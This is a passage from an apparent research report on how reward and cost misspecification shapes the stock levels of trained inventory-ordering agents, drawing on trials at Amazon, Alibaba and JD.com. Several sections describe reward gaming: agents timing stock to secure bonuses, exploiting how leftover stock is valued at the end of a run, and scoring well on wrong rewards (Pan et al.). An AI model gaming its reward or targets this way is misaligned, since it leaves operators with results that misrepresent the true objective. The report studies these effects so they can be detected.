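With the eight-period review, the best stock jumps from 51 to 86 units when the bonus rises from 5 to 25, then barely moves when the bonus doubles. The chance of earning the bonus is under 2% at 51 units and 93% at 86. A small bonus doesn't justify holding the extra stock, and once a bonus is large enough to justify it, the chance of earning it is already so high that a larger bonus adds little reason to stock more. An auditor who saw a system's stock jump like this might suspect that its goals had changed, when someone had only adjusted a bonus. The highest stock in the table, 92 units, would normally require a penalty of about 11.5 per missing unit, but the stated penalty was 1.

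The 84 participants, mostly students, responded less sharply. With the smallest bonus and an eight-period review, they stocked 63 units on average, above the best level of 51. With the largest bonus and a two-period review, they stocked 82, below the best level of 92. A well-trained agent would probably follow the calculated levels more closely, including the jump.

An agent that can change its stock during a review also has an incentive to adjust it according to whether it can still earn a bonus or avoid a fine. Hosseinifard and colleagues modelled a supplier that pays a fine if it fully meets demand in fewer than 80% of periods and earns a bonus at 90%. With ten-period reviews and a low holding cost, the best policy finished at exactly 90% about 96% of the time, and almost never above it. In the last period, its best stock ranged from 0 to 9 units, depending on whether the bonus was still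 undecided. The supplier stocked nothing if it had already secured the bonus or could no longer avoid the fine. These swings are probably larger than they would be in a warehouse, because in the model leftover stock is discarded every period and the supplier pays nothing else for a shortage.

Liang and Atkins (2013), in *Designing service level agreements for inventory management*, recommend penalties proportional to the shortfall, which greatly reduce this kind of gaming. The car-parts chain Pep Boys, for example, charges suppliers that miss its target fill rate 5% of the cost of the items they fail to ship.

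### How the review period changes the target

The fill-rate formula describes a long-run average, but managers judge performance by the month or quarter. Thomas (2005), in *Measuring item fill-rate performance in a finite horizon*, studied how this difference affects stocking decisions. Over a short period, the fill rate depends partly on luck and is, on average, higher than the long-run rate.

The average is higher with short reviews because they give quiet weeks as much weight as busy ones. Suppose a shop starts each of two weeks with 100 units, and demand is 50 in the first week and 150 in the second. The fill rate is 100% in the quiet week and 67% in the busy one, for an average of 83%. Over the two weeks together, the shop supplies 150 of the 200 units demanded, or 75%.

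Heemskerk (2018) repeated Thomas's simulations in *Measuring the effect of the lead-time on the target level performances*. With stock set for a long-run fill rate of 95%, the fill rate averaged 95.8% over five-period reviews, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. It averaged 95.0% over 100-period reviews, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

A company that only needs its short-period average to reach the target can therefore hold slightly less stock than the textbook formula gives. In an example from Tan and colleagues, with a 90% target, a 15-period review and a three-period lead time, the textbook stock achieved 92.7%, and about 4% less stock was enough to meet the target. The reduction is smaller when the review doesn't begin with full shelves.

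A supplier that has to pass every review needs more stock, because a good week can't make up for a bad one. Suppose the customer in the running example checks a 99% fill-rate target every week. With 143 units, the supplier's long-run fill rate is 99%, but it fails about one week in fifteen. To pass 99% of the weekly checks, it needs 168 units, almost as many as for a 99% cycle service level. More than half of the review periods in Chen's sample were a single order or a week, so many fill-rate targets may be much stricter than they look.

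### Setting targets by item

Targets do protect against overstocking caused by a wrong holding cost. A system told to meet an 80% cycle service level at the lowest cost would have held 125 short-lived units even with the wrong holding cost, because the smallest stock that meets a target depends only on demand. Managers can also see within a few months whether a system is meeting its target, but a wrong stockout penalty can go unnoticed for years.

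A supplier's service level is generally not enough to ensure the service a manufacturer wants for its own customers. That service also depends on how the supplier reaches that level, as Choi, Dai and Song (2004) show in *On Measuring Supplier Performance Under Vendor-Managed-Inventory Programs in Capacitated Supply Chains*.

The simplest fix is to set each item's target from its own costs, using x = b/(b+h). This gives 99.3% for the durable item and 80% for the short-lived one. A manager may think 80% is too low, but it corresponds to a fill rate of nearly 97%. The formula requires an estimate of the stockout cost, which the target was meant to avoid, but a rough one is enough. Any guess between 4 and 16 for the short-lived item gives a stock of 113 to 137 units, much closer to the best level than the blanket target's 170. The formula can also be used in reverse to find the stockout cost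 that a target implies. A manager can then say whether a missed sale is worth 198 without knowing its exact cost.

If nobody is willing to guess the penalty for a missed sale, the company can set one fill rate for a group of items and let the optimiser choose the stock levels. A single multiplier then sets the same penalty for every missed sale in the group, so the optimiser holds more of the items that are cheaper to store. For a combined fill rate of 99%, it would hold 179 durable units and 134 short-lived ones. Storing these costs about 17% less than storing 143 of each, and the number of missed sales is the same.

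A service-level target shared across products only makes sense if missed sales of each product matter equally. A pharmacy that applied one target to insulin and sticking plasters together would accept more shortages of insulin, because insulin needs refrigeration and so costs more to store. The pharmacy would therefore need a separate minimum service level for insulin.

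## How holding costs come to be underpriced

A pharmacy would struggle to work out how much refrigeration adds to the cost of storing insulin, because the electricity is on one bill, the refrigerator is on another, and the expired vials may not appear separately anywhere. An engineer who leaves out the costs that are hard to find will set the holding cost h too low.

### What a stored unit costs

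LaLonde and Lambert, in *A Methodology for Calculating the Cost of Holding Inventory* (1976), group these costs into capital, storage space, services such as insurance and tax, and the risk that goods lose value or disappear. Few of them show up in a company's records item by item:

| Cost | What it covers | Where it usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | The return the money would have earned elsewhere | Nowhere, since nobody sends a bill for it |
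| Space | Rent, racking, heating and lighting | One total per building |
| Handling | Counting, moving and restacking | Wages for the whole site |
| Insurance and tax | Charges on the value of the stock | One policy or tax bill |
| Damage and theft | Goods that break or go missing | Write-offs, often for a whole site |
| Spoilage and obsolescence | Goods that expire or go out of date | Often inside the cost of goods sold |
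| Markdowns | Price cuts to clear a surplus | Item by item, but as lower revenue |

By contrast, most companies record purchase prices, sales and stock counts for each item, so a programmer can put them straight into a reward.

Companies can be billed for storage without being able to see what it costs. LaLonde and Lambert studied a food manufacturer that kept goods in more than forty public warehouses. Each warehouse charged a single fee per hundred pounds delivered, covering both storage and handling, so the bill was normally the same whether the goods stayed for a week or a year. To learn how much of the fee was for storage, the researchers had to ask the manager of warehouse operations, who said it was about two cents.

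Some warehouse costs don't belong in the holding cost h. The rent on a half-empty building is the same whether a shelf holds 125 units or 173, so it shouldn't affect the decision to order one more unit.

### How well the 25% figure is supported

The running example sets the durable item's annual holding cost at 25% of its purchase cost, a figure that appears in many textbooks and seems to be a convention rather than a measurement. LaLonde and Lambert cite estimates of 12% to 35% from handbooks and articles going back to 1955, and doubt that the "traditional industry benchmark" of about 25% is accurate. *Inventory Carrying Costs* (1979), by Lambert and Mentzer, gives the same range for the benchmarks that managers were using. Lambert later told the podcast Supply Chain Now that most books that include a holding cost "just throw in" 25%.

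*Spare Parts Inventory Carrying Cost Benchmarks Explained*, a trade guide from Reliable Magazine, found published carrying-cost figures from 12% to 55%, but no authoritative benchmark for spare parts. It credits Lambert and Mentzer with pointing out that the 25% figure had stayed the same for decades while interest rates changed.

The food manufacturer's case shows how much the holding-cost rate depends on the cost of capital. The company had been using 19%, a number its controller could only partly explain and hadn't known was still in use. LaLonde and Lambert calculated 37.8% from the company's accounts. Capital made up 33 percentage points of this, because the company was short of money and expected new investments to return 40% a year before tax. Storage, insurance, tax, damage and theft together came to less than 5 points. With capital valued at 10% before tax, the same method would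 have given about 13%. Lambert made a similar point in the interview, saying that 25% is too high for a company with plenty of cash that would otherwise only put the money into Treasury bills.

Azzi, Battini and colleagues (2014), in *Inventory Holding Costs Measurement*, worked with managers at ten industrial companies, five with forklift trucks and five with automated warehouses, to establish how they calculated holding costs. They found that the type of warehouse could change the result. Castellano and Glock (2021), in *The average-cost formulation of lot sizing models and inventory carrying charges*, reused the figures from the five forklift companies. Holding an item worth €200 cost €44 to €66 a year, or 22% to 33% of its value, when every warehouse cost was included, and 12% to 19% of its value when costs that don't vary with the amount of stock were left out.

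Castellano and Glock argue that only the lower figures should guide orders, which would mean that many companies overprice storage. They are right when a building has room to spare. But if a system's orders fill the building and the company has to rent another, the rent depends on the orders.

The choice of holding charge makes little difference for the durable item, whose best stock is 181 units at 12% a year and 170 at 33%. The short-lived item's true holding cost is 2.00 a week, or 867% of its purchase cost a year, far above the benchmarks of 12% to 55%. An engineer who looks up a typical rate will therefore badly underestimate the cost of holding any item that loses value quickly.

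### Charging only for capital

Many companies don't use the benchmark. *Think You Know Your True Cost of Carrying Inventory* (Global Logistics & Supply Chain Strategies, 2007) reports that John Brockwell of JPMorgan Chase Vastera found that many count only their average cost of capital as holding cost, typically 10% to 12% a year. That leaves out obsolescence, shrinkage, storage and taxes.

In the running example, a holding charge of 10% of the purchase cost is 1.20 a year, or 0.023 a week. The critical ratio is then 8/8.023, or 0.9971, and the calculated best stock is about 183 units for both versions of the product, because the charge doesn't depend on how quickly they lose value. This is 10 units too many for the durable item, which costs less than 0.20 a week. The right level for the short-lived item is 125, so its safety stock is 83 units instead of 25, and its combined cost of storage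 and missed sales rises from 84 to 166 a week.

Smaller charges push the stock higher:

| Annual charge, as a share of purchase cost | h per week | Best stock, normal demand | Best stock, power law with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.058 | 173 | 589 |
| 10% | 0.023 | 183 | 932 |
| 1% | 0.0023 | 203 | 2,944 |
| 0.1% | 0.00023 | 221 | 9,310 |
| 0 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

When demand is normally distributed, the best stock level rises slowly as the holding charge falls. At a charge of zero it has no limit, because one more unit always adds some expected value, 8 × (1 − F(S)) a week. At 250 units, though, that value is only about two millionths of a unit of money, and an agent training on simulated sales will probably never encounter a week with demand that high. Once its stock exceeds the largest demand in the simulation, adding more makes no difference, so 250 units and 250,000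 get the same reward. The stock level it settles on then depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the network's starting weights.

### Amazon's 2022 reward

A reward can restrain stock without a holding cost if it values money now more than money later. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained an ordering agent for Amazon whose basic reward for each week was

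price × units sold − purchase cost × units ordered

The reward is the cash coming in minus the cash going out, with no separate term for storage. The researchers multiplied the reward from t weeks ahead by g^t, where g, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1. Stockpiling therefore lowers the agent's total discounted reward, because the agent pays for the goods now and gets the money back later.

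To see how much, write p for the price and c for the purchase cost, and suppose the agent orders one extra unit for immediate delivery. If demand exceeds the stock, the unit sells and earns p − c. If it doesn't, the unit is left over and next week's order can be one unit smaller. That saves c next week, which is worth g × c today, so the leftover unit costs c − gc, or c(1 − g). Putting p − c in place of b and c(1 − g) in place of h, the critical ratio becomes

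(p − c) / (p − c + c(1 − g))

Madeka and colleagues give this ratio for their baseline, a simple rule that plans one period at a time. The agent doesn't calculate the ratio, but its reward contains the same trade-off.

With a discount factor of 0.9981 a week, c(1 − g) is 0.023 and the best stock is 183 units. Discounting at 10% a year is therefore the same as charging 10% a year for capital and nothing for other holding costs. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024) also leaves out a storage term, and describes the discount factor as the opportunity cost to the business, which is the capital part of the holding cost.

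Lowering g to cover the missing costs would also reduce the value of sales. To charge the short-lived item 2.00 a week, g would have to be about 0.833. If goods took three weeks to arrive and the agent paid when it ordered, a sale at 20 would then be worth only 11.57 at the time of ordering. That is less than the purchase cost of 12, so the agent would stop ordering the item. A single discount factor also makes the holding charge proportional to purchase cost. A pillow and a memory card with the same purchase cost get the same charge, although the pillow takes up far more space.

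The missing storage term doesn't seem to have caused a stockpile at Amazon. In a field trial there, the agent held about 12% less stock than the existing system. An appendix to the 2022 paper also describes a fuller version of the problem, with limits on total storage volume and spending.

### What leftover stock is worth when training ends

The designer of a simulation has to decide what the stock left at the end is worth. Madeka and colleagues list three options: a fraction of what it cost, nothing (as if the retailer had shut down), or whatever another ordering policy could have earned with it. They note that an agent will buy extra stock cautiously if leftovers are worthless, and freely if it can sell them back at a high price.

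The running example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each simulation lasts 104 weeks, the length of Amazon's training data, with g at 0.9981 and no storage charge. Also suppose the agent can't tell when the end is coming, so it keeps the same target throughout. Raising the target by one means buying one more unit for 12 and getting part of that back two years later. Spreading the difference over the 104 weeks gives an equivalent weekly holding cost:

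| Value of leftover stock, as a share of purchase cost | Equivalent holding cost per week | Best stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 165 |
| 50% | 0.075 | 171 |
| 100% | 0.023 | 183 |
| 120% | 0.002 | 203 |
| 125% | below zero | no limit |

Valuing leftover units at zero works like a holding charge of about 55% a year. For the durable item, this more than makes up for the missing storage term, since 165 units is below the correct 173. This protection is accidental and depends on how long the simulation runs. If each run lasted twenty years, the equivalent charge would fall to 0.027 a week.

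Valuing leftover stock at full cost makes the end of the run like any other week, so only discounting discourages the agent from overstocking. Above full cost, the final payment starts to offset the discounting. At about 122% of cost, the gain over two years equals the interest on the money tied up in the stock, and at any higher value the agent profits from unsold goods.

An agent that knows when the run ends can exploit a much smaller error. If leftover stock is valued at 105% of cost, each unit the agent buys in the final week earns about 0.58 without being sold, so its best order is the largest the software allows. If leftover stock is valued at nothing, the agent cuts its final target to 92 units, the same target as for a shop that throws away unsold stock.

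Madeka and colleagues valued leftover stock at zero in their reported tests, and saw no substantial difference in performance when they tried other options. They measured performance by reward, which can be similar even when stock levels differ. In the running example, holding 165 units instead of 183 changes profit by less than 0.1%.

### When the warehouse fills up

With a constant h, the three-hundredth unit costs as much to hold as the third. In a real warehouse, each extra unit costs more to hold as the building fills. Staff have to move some goods to reach others, and eventually the company has to rent more space. A few of the food manufacturer's public warehouses charged a monthly penalty on everything above the agreed maximum.

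Suppose there is room for 150 units of the durable item, and each unit above that costs 0.50 a week in rented space. The 151st unit prevents a missed sale in about 5% of weeks, which makes it worth about 0.38 a week. That is less than the rent, so the best stock is 150. A system with a constant holding cost of 0.058 would hold 173.

Spoilage rises with stock too, because the last units to sell sit longer when there is more stock. If a shop sells 100 units a week, oldest first, the 300th unit sits on the shelf for about three weeks. A product that keeps for two weeks would be worthless by then, though most units in a smaller stock would have sold in time.

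A holding cost measured at normal stock levels can be badly wrong for a stockpile. LaLonde and Lambert entered no cost for obsolescence at a food manufacturer, because its products kept for 18 months and it replaced its stock about 12 times a year. That was reasonable for a month's supply. If an ordering system used the same figures to decide whether to hold two years' supply, it would leave out the cost of food that expired before it was sold.

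Later work at Amazon puts a price on shared space. Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, start from the 2022 reward and subtract a charge for the storage each product takes up. The charge is a multiplier like the one that enforces a minimum fill rate, but it rises when all the products together need more space than the building has. The researchers set it in three steps:

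1. They generate many possible histories of storage limits, with sudden jumps like those when space opens or closes, because Amazon has only one real history.
2. For each one, they search for the weekly prices that would have kept the total stock within the limit.
3. They train a second neural network to forecast those prices, so that each product's agent can order less before space runs out.

The test covered 250,000 products over a year and used 100 invented histories of storage limits. The agent's stock was more than 10% over the limit in 42.2% of weeks without a price on storage space, and in 10.7% of weeks with one. Adding the price also reduced the reward from 102.1 to 100.7, on a scale where a base-stock rule that ignored the limits scored 100. Many of the invented limits were much tighter than real ones, so a real warehouse would overflow less often than these results suggest.

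An agent that is charged for space still needs to be charged for the rest of the holding cost. If the building has plenty of room, the right price for space is zero, and an agent with no charge for spoilage could still order 183 units of the short-lived item.

### Why small cost errors can hide large stockpiles

Inventory researchers have a reassuring reply to all this, which is that costs barely change near the best order size. It comes from a problem in which demand is steady and each order costs a fixed amount A. Larger orders, or lots, save on ordering but take longer to sell. If D is annual demand and h is now the cost per unit per year, the best lot size is √(2AD/h). Ordering Q when the best lot is Q* multiplies the combined cost of ordering and storage by

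½ × (Q/Q* + Q*/Q)

If the holding cost h is set at a quarter of its true value, lots are twice as large as they should be, but the cost rises by only 25%. In the five companies that Castellano and Glock examined, including fixed warehouse costs in h made lots 9% to 32% too small, but they estimated the extra cost at only 0.2% to 0.7%.

Those percentages understate the error because they are shares of totals that consist almost entirely of fixed warehouse costs. (They also appear to be ten times too high for those totals.) Recalculated from the paper's figures, the error adds a modest 0.5% to 7% to the costs that depend on lot size. Charging the durable item 10% instead of 25% would raise those costs by 11%, only slightly more.

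The reassurance fails when the error in h is very large. A capital-only charge understates the short-lived item's holding cost by a factor of about 87. Its lots would be more than nine times the right size, and ordering and storage would cost nearly five times as much as they should. The true cost could be even higher, because this calculation assumes a constant holding cost, and goods that lose value this quickly might not last long enough to sell.

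The lot-size formula also leaves out safety stock, because it assumes that demand is known. For safety stock, the same capital-only charge roughly doubled the short-lived item's weekly cost.

Where the cost curve is flat, the amount of stock can vary a great deal while cost barely changes. With a capital-only charge, holding 300 durable units instead of the best level of 183 lowers the agent's reward by about 2.50 a week, or 0.3% of its profit. Maggiar and colleagues' agent came within half a percent of the best possible policy, and a shortfall of half a percent here would correspond to a stock of about 365 units, twice the best level. When holding costs are this low, an agent can therefore score almost perfectly and still have a large residual because its training stopped a little early.

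## What trained ordering agents did in simulations and company trials

The calculations so far assume that a trained agent finds the stock level that maximises its written reward. Researchers can check this in simulations, because they set the demand and can calculate the best stock level for comparison. A company trial usually compares a new agent only with the system it replaces, so it can show that stock fell but not whether it is still too high.

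### Agents trained at different cost ratios

Alvo and colleagues trained ordering agents with stockout penalties of 4, 9, 19 and 39 per unit, keeping the holding cost at 1 per period. Demand averaged 5 units a period with a standard deviation of 1.6, and customers waited for missing items. The researchers trained a separate network for each of 24 combinations of penalty and lead time. They published costs rather than stock levels, but the newsvendor formula gives the best levels:

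| Stockout penalty | Best stock, lead time of 1 period | Agent's cost above the optimum | Best stock, lead time of 20 periods | Agent's cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.9 | 0.03% | 111.2 | 0.01% |
| 9 | 12.9 | 0.03% | 114.4 | 0.05% |
| 19 | 13.7 | 0.04% | 117.1 | 0.05% |
| 39 | 14.4 | 0.04% | 119.4 | 0.03% |

Raising the penalty nearly tenfold adds about 2.5 units, or half a period's demand, at the shorter lead time. A large surplus would show in the percentages, because holding costs are substantial in this problem and the percentages leave out revenue. If storage were cheap, an agent could hold a large surplus and still earn a near-perfect reward. With a penalty of 39 and a lead time of 1, a constant error of 0.07 units in the stock target would cost more than the 0.04% that the researchers measured.

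Alvo and colleagues scored each agent on the same costs they had used to train it. But if a company's true stockout penalty were 4 and someone typed 39, the company would get the same agent that they trained with a penalty of 39. That agent would aim for 14.4 units instead of 11.9, and the company's true costs would be about 43% above the minimum.

They repeated the test with lost sales, running 12 training set-ups for each of 16 combinations of penalty and lead time. All 192 runs came within 0.25% of the optimum, the smallest gap they could detect.

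Maggiar and colleagues trained a single network, drawing each product's costs at random. Even a flawlessly trained system like this can overstock a new product if someone enters the wrong cost for it.

To check what the network had learned, the researchers set the stock of 1,000 products to zero and compared the agent's order for each with the best stock target. The two matched well, with larger errors for products whose demand varied more. The researchers also tested a planner that was given the costs, the newsvendor formula and the general shape of demand, but had to estimate each product's demand from the same 32 periods of data as the agent. It earned the same as the agent, so the agent's 0.41% shortfall against the best policy seems to come from limited demand data rather than from mishandling the costs.

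Agents are less reliable in situations they rarely met in training. When Maggiar and colleagues added a lead time of two periods, the agent earned more than the standard ordering rules. But at stock levels it seldom visited, its orders sometimes rose as stock rose, which never happens under the best policy. A duplicated delivery could push a real warehouse to such a level, and the agent might then add to the surplus. The researchers started their simulations from random stock levels partly for this reason. As they point out, an agent that always starts with empty shelves would rarely see a large surplus and so would never learn when to get rid of one.

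An ordering rule with correct costs can also overstock if it relies on a wrong assumption about what customers do when an item is out of stock. Alvo and colleagues tested this using 32,768 sales histories from the Ecuadorian grocer Corporación Favorita, with invented costs and lead times of four to six weeks. One rule forecast demand over the lead time and ordered up to the newsvendor level. It ordered far too much because it treated each missed sale as a backorder to be filled from later stock, when in the simulation those customers had left. This surplus counts as residual among the four stock levels because neither the written costs nor the demand forecast justifies it. The trained agent learned to order less when a stockout was likely before the next delivery, and earned up to 22% more than the best rule.

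None of these experiments trained an agent on one set of costs and scored it on another. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran that kind of test outside inventory control in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They gave agents deliberately wrong rewards for controlling traffic, setting pandemic policy, managing blood sugar and playing an Atari game. More capable agents often scored higher on the wrong reward and lower on the true reward, and in some cases that score dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. A wrong stockout penalty should usually have a more gradual effect, because the best stock level rises smoothly with the penalty. A bonus for meeting a service target could make stock jump suddenly.

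### The price of a stockout at Alibaba

Alibaba's objective has no explicit stockout penalty, but the weight that Xie and colleagues used, about two days of turnover time for each point of the stockout rate, implies one. One point is one stockout day in every hundred. Two days of turnover time means holding an extra two days' sales on each of those hundred days. So

1 stockout day = 2 days' sales held for 100 days = 1 day's sales held for 200 days

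If a stockout day loses a whole day's demand, the penalty per missed unit (b) is 200 times the cost of storing a unit for a day (h). If the shelf empties halfway through the day's demand, the same charge is spread over half as many lost sales, so b/h is 400. Alibaba also counts a day as a stockout when the last unit goes to the last customer, so some of its stockout days lose no sales.

A ratio of 200 with h measured per day equals about 29 with h measured per week, while the durable item in the running example has a true weekly ratio of 138. The daily ratio of 200 sets the penalty for a missed sale of that item at about 1.65, when the true loss is 8. For the short-lived item, it sets the penalty at about 57, which is seven times too high.

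These figures apply to the objective that Xie and colleagues used in an offline test. The live system automatically converts managers' service and turnover goals into reward weights. The researchers don't publish those weights, so outsiders can't work out the specification gap for any product on Tmall.

### When an agent does worse on both measures

The same offline test shows how much the training method can matter when the reward stays fixed. Xie and colleagues compared Alibaba's method, which relies on a learned estimate of each order's cost, with Amazon's differentiable simulator. They trained agents on 50,000 sales histories from July to September 2024, then tested them on 5,000 from February to April 2025.

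They also tried building two ideas from inventory theory into the agents:

- **Stock target:** the network chooses a base-stock level, and the software places the order that restores it.
- **Demand multiples:** the network chooses how much weight to give recent sales, older sales, two demand forecasts and a constant. The software combines them into an order.

The stock target and the demand multiples both leave the reward unchanged. The target discourages large orders when the warehouse is already full, and the multiples help one network handle both products that sell 10 units a week and products that sell 10,000.

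The table compares each agent with the one that used Alibaba's training method and both ideas. Positive numbers are worse, and the last column combines the two measures, counting each point as two days.

| Training method | Built-in structure | Stockout rate, points | Turnover time, days | Combined, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cost estimate | None | +10.10 | +6.13 | +26.33 |
| Learned cost estimate | Stock target | +6.03 | +6.46 | +18.52 |
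| Learned cost estimate | Demand multiples | +4.41 | −0.41 | +8.41 |
| Learned cost estimate | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differentiable simulator | None | +2.10 | −1.25 | +2.95 |
| Differentiable simulator | Stock target | +2.18 | −2.81 | +1.55 |
| Differentiable simulator | Demand multiples | +1.74 | +3.80 | +7.28 |
| Differentiable simulator | Both | +1.91 | +0.23 | +4.05 |

The agent that used Alibaba's method with no built-in structure held 6.13 more days of stock and still ran out on ten more days in every hundred. Every agent in the table had the same reward, so a higher stockout penalty does not explain the difference, though an auditor who looked only at the surplus might suspect one. Each agent had only ten rounds of tuning, which took about a day each, and Xie and colleagues accept that a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

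An agent can do worse on both measures by stocking too much of one product and too little of another. Suppose a shop sells two products like the durable item, each with a best stock of 173 units. If an agent holds 300 of one and 60 of the other, total stock rises from 346 to 360, yet the second product runs out about nine weeks in ten.

When a well-trained agent orders a single product, a heavier weight on stockouts leads to more stock and fewer stockouts, and a lighter weight does the reverse. If a product has both more stock and more stockouts than a good policy would produce, wrong weights can't be the whole explanation. More likely causes are poor training, bad forecasts or a faulty ordering rule.

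In *ORPR*, a study at the Chinese retailer JD.com, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a simple rule, rather than an agent trained on a reward, that ordered the 85th percentile of forecast demand. The rule led to 1.82 more days of stock than reference decisions that an optimiser had calculated from actual sales, but its in-stock rate, the share of days without a stockout, was 7.12 percentage points lower.

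The reverse inference, from an agent's balance of stock and stockouts to the weights in its reward, is weaker. In the Alibaba test, the differentiable simulator with a stock target held 2.81 fewer days of stock than the best agent and ran out more often. That looks like the effect of a lighter stockout weight, but both used the same reward. Imperfect training can shift the balance between stock and stockouts as well as worsen both.

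Totals across products can also be misleading. If the penalty for one durable product is 1,000 times too high and the penalty for another is four times too low, their combined stock rises from 346 to about 387 units and missed sales more than double, even with a perfectly trained agent. An auditor therefore needs to compare stock and stockouts product by product.

Too little training data can also make an agent perform badly, even when the costs it is given are right. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues gave agents the correct costs but only ten invented demand histories to train on and ten for checking progress. The agents' costs were 3% to 45% above the optimum. The differentiable simulator did worst, although it had come within 0.25% of the optimum in Alvo and colleagues' lost-sales test, where it had 32,768 histories.

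### From pilot to full deployment at Alibaba

Alibaba first tried the new agent on 10% of its imported products in July 2024. Xie and colleagues compared changes in these products with changes in the other 90% over the same period. The stockout rate fell by 0.83 percentage points and turnover time fell by 9.53 days.

Improvement on both measures suggests that the new agent was ordering better, rather than just weighting stockouts differently. But the company had picked products with serious inventory problems. Some of them might have recovered without a new agent, and the gain is weak evidence of what would happen with a typical product.

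The results were more modest when Alibaba extended the agent to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones in April 2025. Turnover time fell by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no clear change in stockouts. The largest reduction was 4.04 days, for the best-selling domestic products, while turnover time for slow sellers fell by only 0.64 days.

Too few products remained on the old system for a comparison, so Xie and colleagues simulated what it would have done with April's actual delivery times and ordering intervals. Because they compared real stock with simulated stock, errors in the simulation could look like gains or losses from the new agent. The old domestic system was also easier to beat because it used a cruder search for order quantities.

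In July and August 2025, turnover time for imported products was about 20% lower than a year earlier. The researchers don't attribute the whole change to the agent, because they couldn't control for everything else that had changed. Still, Alibaba had retrained the agent by then, as it aims to do about every six weeks, and stock had not risen again. By October the agent was ordering for all products.

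Alibaba estimates that the April rollout reduced stock by 350 million RMB, assuming average stock of 5 billion RMB. It estimates the resulting saving in capital costs at 13.3 million RMB a year, about 3.8% of the value of the stock removed. That excludes storage space, insurance, damage and obsolescence. At the conventional holding cost of 25% a year, the saving would be 87.5 million RMB, although the true figure depends on how much of the other costs the company can avoid.

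If capital were the only holding cost, the implied stockout price of 200 days' storage would be about 2% of a unit's value at the 3.8% rate. Most retailers lose more than that when they miss a sale, so the published weight looks too low for many durable goods, unless a typical stockout day loses only a small part of a day's demand. The weight gives little reason to expect widespread overstocking on Tmall, though products that spoil or go out of date quickly could still be overstocked.

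### Why stock fell in one Amazon trial and rose in two others

Amazon's earlier trials are a reminder that more stock need not mean a worse reward. Andaz and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, report three trials at what they call "a large e-retailer". Each lasted several months and compared an agent with the retailer's existing base-stock system across thousands of products:

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
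|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries in the training simulation | Whole order arrives at once | Orders can arrive in parts or fall short | Orders can arrive in parts or fall short |
| Stock | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Quantity ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | No clear change |
| Sales | No clear change | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Reward | No clear change | +3.5% | +2.7% |

In Trial 1, the field trial from the 2022 paper on Amazon's agent, the reported fall in stock was about 12%. The researchers had trained the agent in a simulation where delivery times varied but each order arrived complete. Real suppliers often send an order in several shipments, or send 75 units when the retailer asked for 100.

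For the later trials, Andaz and colleagues trained a model on past purchase orders to predict how much of an order would arrive and when. They then trained the new agent in a simulation that used these predictions. When they tested both agents in a simulation with these more realistic deliveries, the old agent earned 9.6% more than a base-stock rule and the new one earned 17.8% more than the rule. The new agent placed larger orders, especially for products whose suppliers tended to send less than the retailer ordered.

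The researchers also ran the old agent from the first trial in the new simulation, and the predicted change in stock was consistent with the fall they had seen in the real warehouses. Modelling deliveries accurately therefore seems to matter a great deal for predicting how much stock an agent will hold.

The order quantities are harder to explain. In trial 1 the agent ordered 31.1% more than the existing system but held less stock, while in trial 2 it ordered less and held more. Perhaps suppliers in trial 1 kept sending partial deliveries and the agent kept reordering what was missing, but that wouldn't explain trial 2.

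The higher reward in trials 2 and 3 suggests that the extra stock was worth having under the retailer's written objective. Sales rose along with stock, but because that objective has no separate storage charge, the higher reward doesn't show whether the extra 11.1% would still be profitable after the costs of warehouse space, spoilage and obsolescence.

Trial 3 also gives some idea of how closely a company can predict stock levels before deployment. Simulations led the researchers to expect that the agent would hold about as much stock as the existing system, but it held 3.3% more. A difference that small in a live system would give an auditor little reason to look for a hidden goal.

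### Lower stock and fewer stockouts at JD.com

In September 2025, Zhao and colleagues put a new agent in charge of ordering 331 snack products at JD.com, across 3,899 product-warehouse pairs. The company reported that over 30 days it held 5.27 fewer days of stock for these products than for similar products on the old system, and that their in-stock rate was 2.29 percentage points higher.

Managers chose the products, favouring those whose automated orders staff rarely changed. The researchers looked for comparison products with similar demand and turnover. The two groups might still have differed, so the researchers also compared each group with its own results from September 2024, when both were on the old system. This reduced the estimated improvement to 4.07 fewer days of stock and 0.47 points more availability. Most of the apparent gain in availability therefore seems to predate the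 new agent, but most of the reduction in stock remained.

A month of snack sales can't show how the agent would handle slow-moving spare parts or a year with several large promotions. The trial also couldn't measure the sales lost to stockouts, because the company has no record of what customers would have bought. Company employees helped write the paper, as at Alibaba and Amazon, and a retailer has less reason to publish a trial that went badly.

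JD.com trained its agent in a way that avoids setting a single price for stockouts. An optimiser first calculated reference orders that kept the value of stock as low as possible while limiting total lost sales. The researchers trained a network to copy these orders, then improved it with reinforcement learning. Half of the reward in that last stage depended on staying close to the reference orders. The other half came from a simulation:

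- The agent gained a point if its order improved on the reference in both turnover and lost sales.
- It lost a point if its order was worse on both.
- It got nothing if one measure improved and the other got worse.

Under the simulated half of the reward, an agent gains nothing by stockpiling to prevent stockouts, because higher stock cancels the benefit of fewer lost sales. The drawback is that the agent also gains nothing from extra stock that would be well worth its cost, such as stock for a busy holiday.

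Zhao and colleagues found this kind of caution when they tested an agent on data from a major promotion. The agent cut holding costs by 3.67% and stockout costs by 14.00% compared with the existing system. They then trained it further on a small set of decisions by experts, who put more emphasis on keeping products available during promotions. The saving in holding costs shrank to 1.47%, but the saving in stockout costs grew to 17.60%, which raised the total saving from 9.9% to 11.2%. Training on the experts' decisions had the same effect as a heavier stockout weight would have, and the extra stock reduced stockout costs by more than it added to holding costs.

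The reference orders still depend on how many lost sales are allowed. Zhao and colleagues adjusted that limit until simulated turnover matched the company's actual past turnover. Managers then don't have to put a price on a missed sale, but the method treats their past stock levels as a guide to what they wanted. If they had been holding too much stock, the agent would be trained on reference orders that included the same surplus.

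## Overstocking by language-model agents when the costs are stated correctly

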